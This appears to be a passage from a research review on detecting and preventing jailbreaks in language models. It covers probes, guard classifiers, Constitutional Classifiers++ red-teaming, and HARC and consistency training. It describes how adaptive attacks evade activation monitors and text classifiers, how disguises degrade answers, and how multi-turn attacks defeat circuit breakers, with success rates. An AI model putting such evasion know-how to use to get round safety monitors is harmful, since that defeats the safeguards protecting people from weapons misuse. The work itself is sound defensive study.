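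A test by Alotaibi and Ahmed shows that a probe can miss much of what is readable inside a model. Their middle-layer probe on Vicuna-7B blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts adapted to it. They also ran their safeguards on a shared set of 800 attack prompts from eight searches. Seven of the searches each targeted a different safeguard, and the other targeted Vicuna with no safeguard. The guard model in the table is a separate 8-billion-parameter model that classifies the text of requests and replies.

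| Safeguard | Attack prompts blocked, of 800 | Attack prompts that still got a harmful answer | Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 26% |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 26% |

The guard model and the middle-layer probe led to the same rate of wrongful refusals, so the guard didn't succeed merely by being stricter. It could recognise nearly all of these attacks from their text, which Vicuna's activations also encode, so the information needed to detect them was still present. The probe failed because the attacks had moved its scores into the range of harmless prompts.

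The attacker didn't need to know about the probe to get past it. When the search ignored all safeguards, 76 of its 100 final prompts got harmful answers from Vicuna, and the probe would have stopped one of them. Over all 800 prompts, the probe prevented 19 harmful answers, 15 of them from the search aimed at one other safeguard. The probe therefore fails largely as other probes do on unfamiliar wrappers, and an adaptive attacker only makes that failure complete.

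Guard models that read the text can also be fooled. Attacks aimed at the guard model itself succeeded 3% of the time with one kind of search and 19% with another, which used a thirtieth of the budget. Success also depends on the target model. Llama 2 7B refuses more readily, and the first search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests to it with no safeguard in place.

An attacker can try to disguise content that would reveal the attack, but the disguise may make the answer less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks that disguised the exchange. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of advanced science, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first disguise left about 15% of the model's advantage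 over guessing, and the second about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find disguises that degrade the answers less.

Those disguises targeted text classifiers, and evading an activation monitor may require less of a sacrifice. Derya and Sunar summarise earlier research in which Bailey and colleagues evaded leading activation monitors while the model still gave harmful answers. Some of those monitors used the Mahalanobis distance on thousands of dimensions, so measuring more of the activation isn't enough to make a detector robust.

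### Rebuilding a detector after it fails

Derya and Sunar attacked the detector JBShield and also tried to replace it. JBShield had reportedly stopped every optimised-suffix attack on Llama 3 8B, but their adaptive attack on the same model succeeded in 46.2% of cases on average and 53.4% in the best setting. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind still left the attack's success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%.

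Their replacement is the outlier detector described earlier, which uses 15 readings along the refusal direction. Even when the attacker knew everything about the detector, the best adaptive attack succeeded on 7% of 100 test prompts (95% interval about 3% to 14%) and took 13 times as many search steps. The attacks could still make the model answer about 95% of the time, so the detector provided nearly all of the protection.

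Derya and Sunar attribute this to a fundamental conflict between the attacker's aims. They think suppressing refusal and matching harmless prompts push the activations in opposite directions. That can't be true in general, because an ordinary harmless request has both a weak refusal signal and a harmless profile. In their own measurements, harmless and refused prompts mostly lie on opposite sides of zero, so moving away from refusal should bring an attack closer to the harmless group.

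A more modest explanation, which fits the results, is that matching 15 readings is harder than lowering one. A better search could overcome that difficulty. The paper's formula for the attack also doesn't match its written description. The 7% is therefore one attack's result and doesn't establish a limit on what others could achieve.

The new detector also did worse than JBShield on two attacks that weren't designed against it. It caught 72% of AutoDAN's prompts, while JBShield caught 97%, and it trailed by 19 percentage points on PAIR. These figures measure the share of prompts flagged, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of harmful answers an adaptive attack obtained. But they show that the new detector gained some of its resistance to one attack by becoming worse at detecting others.

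### Do different detectors miss the same attacks?

Combining detectors helps to the extent that they miss different attacks. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attack prompts, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%, which is still better than 20% but three times what independence would give.

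Even this formula can mislead when an attacker targets the whole system at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked six safeguards on Vicuna separately, leaving out the guard model, and found that 47% of requests could get past every one of them. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard. Using both probes gave no benefit, since 75% of attacks got past the pair and 73% got past the better probe alone. The six safeguards together also refused 82% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, which makes the combination nearly unusable.

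Pairing a probe with a classifier that reads text looks more promising. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, in which people deliberately tried to get a system to give information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and averaging the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

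That test used exchanges fixed in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the two detectors. An attacker who did adapt might find prompts that both miss, even though the correlation on old attacks was low.

### Keeping the score from the attacker

An attacker who can calculate a detector's score can check every change to a prompt against it. The operator of a commercial model can prevent this by keeping the weights and the detector private, so that users see only the reply or a notice that it was blocked. Derya and Sunar point out that Bailey and colleagues' attack required access to the vectors that represent a model's input, which someone who can only type prompts doesn't have.

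This protection is unavailable for open-weight models, whose users can read the activations or run the model without the detector. It is also incomplete for private models, because each blocked or answered attempt gives the attacker a little information, and some attacks need none. The Vicuna search that did not account for any safeguards would have got past the probe almost every time, however well the operator had hidden it.

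### Constitutional Classifiers++ under attack

The most extensive public test of a probe-based defence against human attackers comes from the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations on every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the reply together. For those exchanges, the system calculates

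final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, so the training method averages the probe's output over 16 tokens and gives most weight to the places where that output most strongly indicates harm. The probe can then score an innocent opening as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. This trains it to detect harmful content, not to distinguish jailbreaks that work from those that fail.

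The second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so an attacker who gets a low enough probe score defeats both. This is difficult because the threshold for passing exchanges on is low. The attack must score below the most suspicious 5.5% of ordinary traffic. If the probe worked alone and refused 0.05% of traffic, the attack would only have to score below the top 0.05%.

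Red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work across many questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table compares the final system with the three that preceded it.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
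|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and discovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No strategy got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. This is much stronger evidence than a test on old attacks, because people were trying to get past this system.

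The results show that the probe made the system far cheaper to run without an obvious loss of protection. They are weaker evidence that the final system is more robust than the others, because one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to estimate a rate. If the system had the same rate per attempt as the two text classifiers in sequence, that many attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one. Even at the rate of the oldest system in the table, that chance would be about 12%. Both percentages assume that attempts are independent.

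The new system's refusal rate was 0.05%, down from 0.38% for the first published version, though two of the intermediate systems had slightly lower rates. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also claims that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The results on Vicuna and Llama 3 contradict this as a general rule. It could still be true of Claude's probe, but the red-teaming can't establish that because the attackers also faced a text classifier.

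Stronger attackers may also do better than the participants in these tests. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Hours of human red-teaming are therefore no longer a good measure of the strongest available attack.

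Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. This assessment doesn't cover the weapons probe, because the work focuses on misbehaviour by the model that its written output doesn't reveal. Lindsey considers such monitoring increasingly urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves text monitors less to catch.

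## Does repairing the link between recognition and refusal stop jailbreaks?

Training a model to refuse when it recognises harm stops many jailbreaks, including kinds of attack that weren't in the training data. But this doesn't prove that jailbreaks work by breaking the link between recognising harm and refusing. The same training also makes the model refuse more readily in general, which by itself protects against many attacks.

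Editing activations often made models refuse harmless requests too, but training can teach a model when to refuse. Training can also test whether jailbreaks work by breaking the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If they do, strengthening that link should protect against unfamiliar attacks as long as the model still recognizes the harm, but it should help much less against attacks that hide the harm from the model.

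### How HARC trains the two signals

The most direct test comes from *HARC*, whose measurements showed that a harm signal often returns while the model writes a jailbroken answer. Its training method, also called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), adds a small set of new weights, about 1% of the size of Llama-3.1-8B, and trains only those. Each step uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. For a harmful request, the loss is

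loss = max(0, 0.5 − harm) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal).

Here "harm" is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction. "Refusal" is the same measure at the last template token, using the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training pushes each score up until it reaches 0.5. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, harm) + max(0, refusal), so training pushes positive scores down towards zero.

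Some attacks leave no harm signal in the prompt, so the researchers also apply the same losses to the opening of the reply, using their reply directions. However, the only replies to harmful requests that they list in the training data are refusals, so the reply loss may never have acted on a harmful answer in progress.

The losses apply to the layers where harm and refusal are most distinct and where the prompt and reply versions of each direction still agree. The number of layers grows from two to four over the first 1,000 of 4,000 steps. Because training shifts the activations, the directions gradually go out of date. Every 200 steps, the researchers compute fresh ones from the partly trained model and blend them in:

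new direction = 0.7 × old direction + 0.3 × fresh direction,

rescaled to length one.

Two more losses act on the model's output. One makes a written refusal more likely after a harmful request. The other preserves general ability by penalising any change in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless conversations, and it has ten times the weight of each of the other losses.

Despite the method's name, the formula does not make refusal depend on harm. A harmful request with a refusal score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.4 whether its harm score is 0.6 or 0.9. Training raises the refusal score on every request that the dataset labels harmful, whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. A link may still form as a by-product, because the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar after training, both in the trained layers and in later ones.

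### What HARC stopped

The researchers tested four attacks on 100 harmful requests each: PAIR, persuasive rewording (PAP), nested fiction (DeepInception) and CodeAttack. The training data contained no prompts from the four test sets. The average attack score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B, a roughly 4.7-fold reduction in each model.

This score, which *HARC* calls an attack success rate, is an average severity. A judge model rates each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale the mean to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.092 could come from 9% of replies being fully harmful or from 37% being vague and mostly safe.

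The table compares HARC with five other methods. False refusals are the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest that the model refuses. Ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, maths, coding, instruction-following and conversation.

| Method | Llama: attack score | Llama: false refusals | Llama: ability | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: false refusals | Qwen: ability |
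|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Training on refusal text | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Training on preferred replies (DPO) | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
| Representation bending | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
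| Conditional steering | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 | 0.589 | 12.6% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |

In each model, some methods had lower attack scores than HARC, but those methods refused about half or more of the harmless requests. HARC also lowered the attack score in larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers describe false refusals in these larger models as close to the original level. That understates the change in Qwen2.5-72B, which went from refusing 2.7% of a second set of harmless requests to refusing 14.8%.

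The score fell 4.7-fold on average, but the drop varied widely between attacks. On PAIR, persuasion and nested fiction together, it fell about 17-fold in the smaller Llama and 11-fold in the smaller Qwen. On CodeAttack, it fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. The broken-link account predicts this difference, because CodeAttack leaves the weakest harm signal of the attacks the researchers measured. After training, PAIR prompts moved close to plain harmful requests on both directions, while CodeAttack prompts stayed close to harmless ones.

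The researchers' explanation for this failure, that the loss hardly affects an activation nearly perpendicular to both directions, is doubtful. Cosine similarity responds most strongly to a small change when the two vectors are perpendicular. The training data also included no CodeAttack prompts, so the loss never acted on them. A simpler explanation is that what the model learned from plain requests didn't carry over to requests hidden in code.

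### Separating the link from practice at refusing

HARC also trains the model to write refusals, which could account for most of its success. The researchers added the losses one at a time, which helps separate the effect of this training from the effect of repairing the link between recognition and refusal. The attack scores below are averages across PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack.

| Losses used | Llama: attack score | Llama: false refusals | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: false refusals |
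|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and ability preservation | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Both of those, plus the prompt directions | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Both of those, plus the reply directions | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| All four (HARC) | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

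The losses that don't use directions account for about 70% of HARC's total reduction in Llama and half in Qwen. Adding the directions roughly halves the remaining score and lowers false refusals, so they add something that refusal text doesn't. But no version uses the directions without refusal text, and none raises only the refusal score. The extra benefit could therefore come from a stronger link to harm or from a second way of teaching the model to refuse.

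Protection against unfamiliar attacks can't show which of these explanations is right. In Llama, training on refusal text alone cut PAIR's score from 0.470 to 0.047, slightly below the 0.060 with HARC, even though the training data contained no PAIR prompts.

The individual attacks, which are a sharper test, give no clear sign that each loss works by catching the harm signal at the point where it appears. PAIR's harm signal appears in Llama only during the reply, so training the reply directions should help more against it than training the prompt directions, but it helped slightly less (0.110 against 0.080). Against CodeAttack, training the reply directions helped more in Llama, as *HARC* predicts, but training the prompt directions helped more in Qwen. These are single training runs, so small differences mean little.

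### Making a wrapped request look like the plain one

Consistency training takes a different approach and needs no harmfulness direction. It uses pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a wrapped version that it answers, and trains the model to treat the second like the first. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Output consistency training teaches the model to give the wrapped request the reply that it gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training, which they introduced, minimises

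loss = average of ‖activation on the wrapped request − original model's activation on the plain request‖²

over all layers and over the tokens with which both prompts end. Training on every token made the process unstable. The idea came from activation patching, since copying activations from a plain prompt into a wrapped one already changes behaviour. Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce the copied values itself.

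The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on requests from the ClearHarm collection, and how often each model answered harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

| Model | Attack success: original | Attack success: activation training | Attack success: output training | Harmless answered: original | Harmless answered: activation training | Harmless answered: output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
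| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

Output training stopped far more attacks in every model but caused more false refusals, most of all in Gemini. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, so it is weaker evidence of transfer than HARC's test.

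Output training also seems to work without restoring the internal state that the plain request produces. In Gemma 3 4B, it moved the activations for wrapped and plain prompts further apart while making the outputs more alike. Irpan and colleagues measured this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, not on jailbreaks. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a model can learn to resist a wrapper by a new internal route, and we can infer little from its resistance about how the wrapper used to work.

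The benefits of output training may also depend on how it is set up. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma 3 27B in this way on jailbreaks, and the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm requests barely changed, from 49% to 51%. Training the model instead to stay calm after repeated rejection by a user raised the rate to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

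### Training against an attacker who adapts

*HARC* tests its defense against an attacker who can retrain the model, but not against attackers who know which directions the defense trains. Retraining on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC's protection in Llama, while circuit breakers kept some of their protection until about 400.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) put consistency training through a harder test in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They trained five models that reason in writing before they answer, using about 100 pairs of prompts for each. They then trained a separate model to attack each defended one and gave each attacker 40 attempts at every request. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, and the loss of accuracy on MMLU.

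| Model | Success: original | Success: output training | Success: activation training | MMLU: original | MMLU: activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

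Activation training did better here, reversing the earlier ranking. One likely reason is that output training has to fit a long written chain of reasoning, while activation training acts just before the reasoning starts. When Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance, models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, while most of those with output training lost much of their protection.

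The result is limited evidence of robustness because the attacker started from examples similar to the training attacks, and the evaluation didn't include attacks that use the model's gradients. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the models started refusing harmless requests that sound harmful.

Activation training comes closest to separating the effect of repairing the link from the effect of practice at refusing, because it uses no refusal text. But the plain and wrapped requests usually shared only about six tokens, all from the chat template, where activations reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. The training therefore copies a state of being about to refuse. A steering test supports this reading. Adding the average activation change from training to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting that change from the trained model made it comply with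 most of them. The effect was equally clear in Qwen3-1.7B but only partial in the other three models. Shah and colleagues interpret the training as mapping disguised requests onto the model's existing representation of the harm, but the steering test measures only refusal.

Matching activations can't teach a model to resist prefilled replies when it is trained on them, because they leave no difference in the prompt for the training to remove. Gautam and colleagues found that activation methods taught the model essentially nothing when it was trained on such attacks, while output training eliminated the attacks' effect. But a Qwen3-8B model that Shah and colleagues trained on reworded requests refused all 82 jailbreaks, even when given compliant reasoning and the first sentence of a harmful answer. A strong refusal signal learned from one kind of attack can apparently withstand another kind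 that would have been useless for training.

### Protection without repairing the link

Some defences work without strengthening the link from harm to refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) find a refusal direction, ablate it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the new direction the model relies on, ablate both, and repeat. The finished model has several refusal mechanisms, so an attack that suppresses one leaves others working. Six attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. This suggests the number of routes to refusal matters as well as the strength of any one route, though the method also trains the model on 5,000 written refusals.

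Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, are meant to disrupt harmful answers rather than produce refusals. They train a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original model's activations on the same text. In the developers' tests, unfamiliar single-prompt attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Attacks spread over a conversation have succeeded much more often. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that 54.2% of automated attempts succeeded against a Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. *D-Judge* (2026) reports a better result for the same defence, which reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks from 45.6% to 17.0%.

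Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded to find out why the defence hadn't activated. They kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model read. The more it had read, the fewer tokens of the answer a probe classified as harmful. The probe was trained only on single exchanges, so the conversation may have changed the harm signal in a way the probe couldn't detect, without erasing it. If the signal is instead as weak as the probe's results suggest, strengthening its link to refusal would do little, even while the model is writing the answer.
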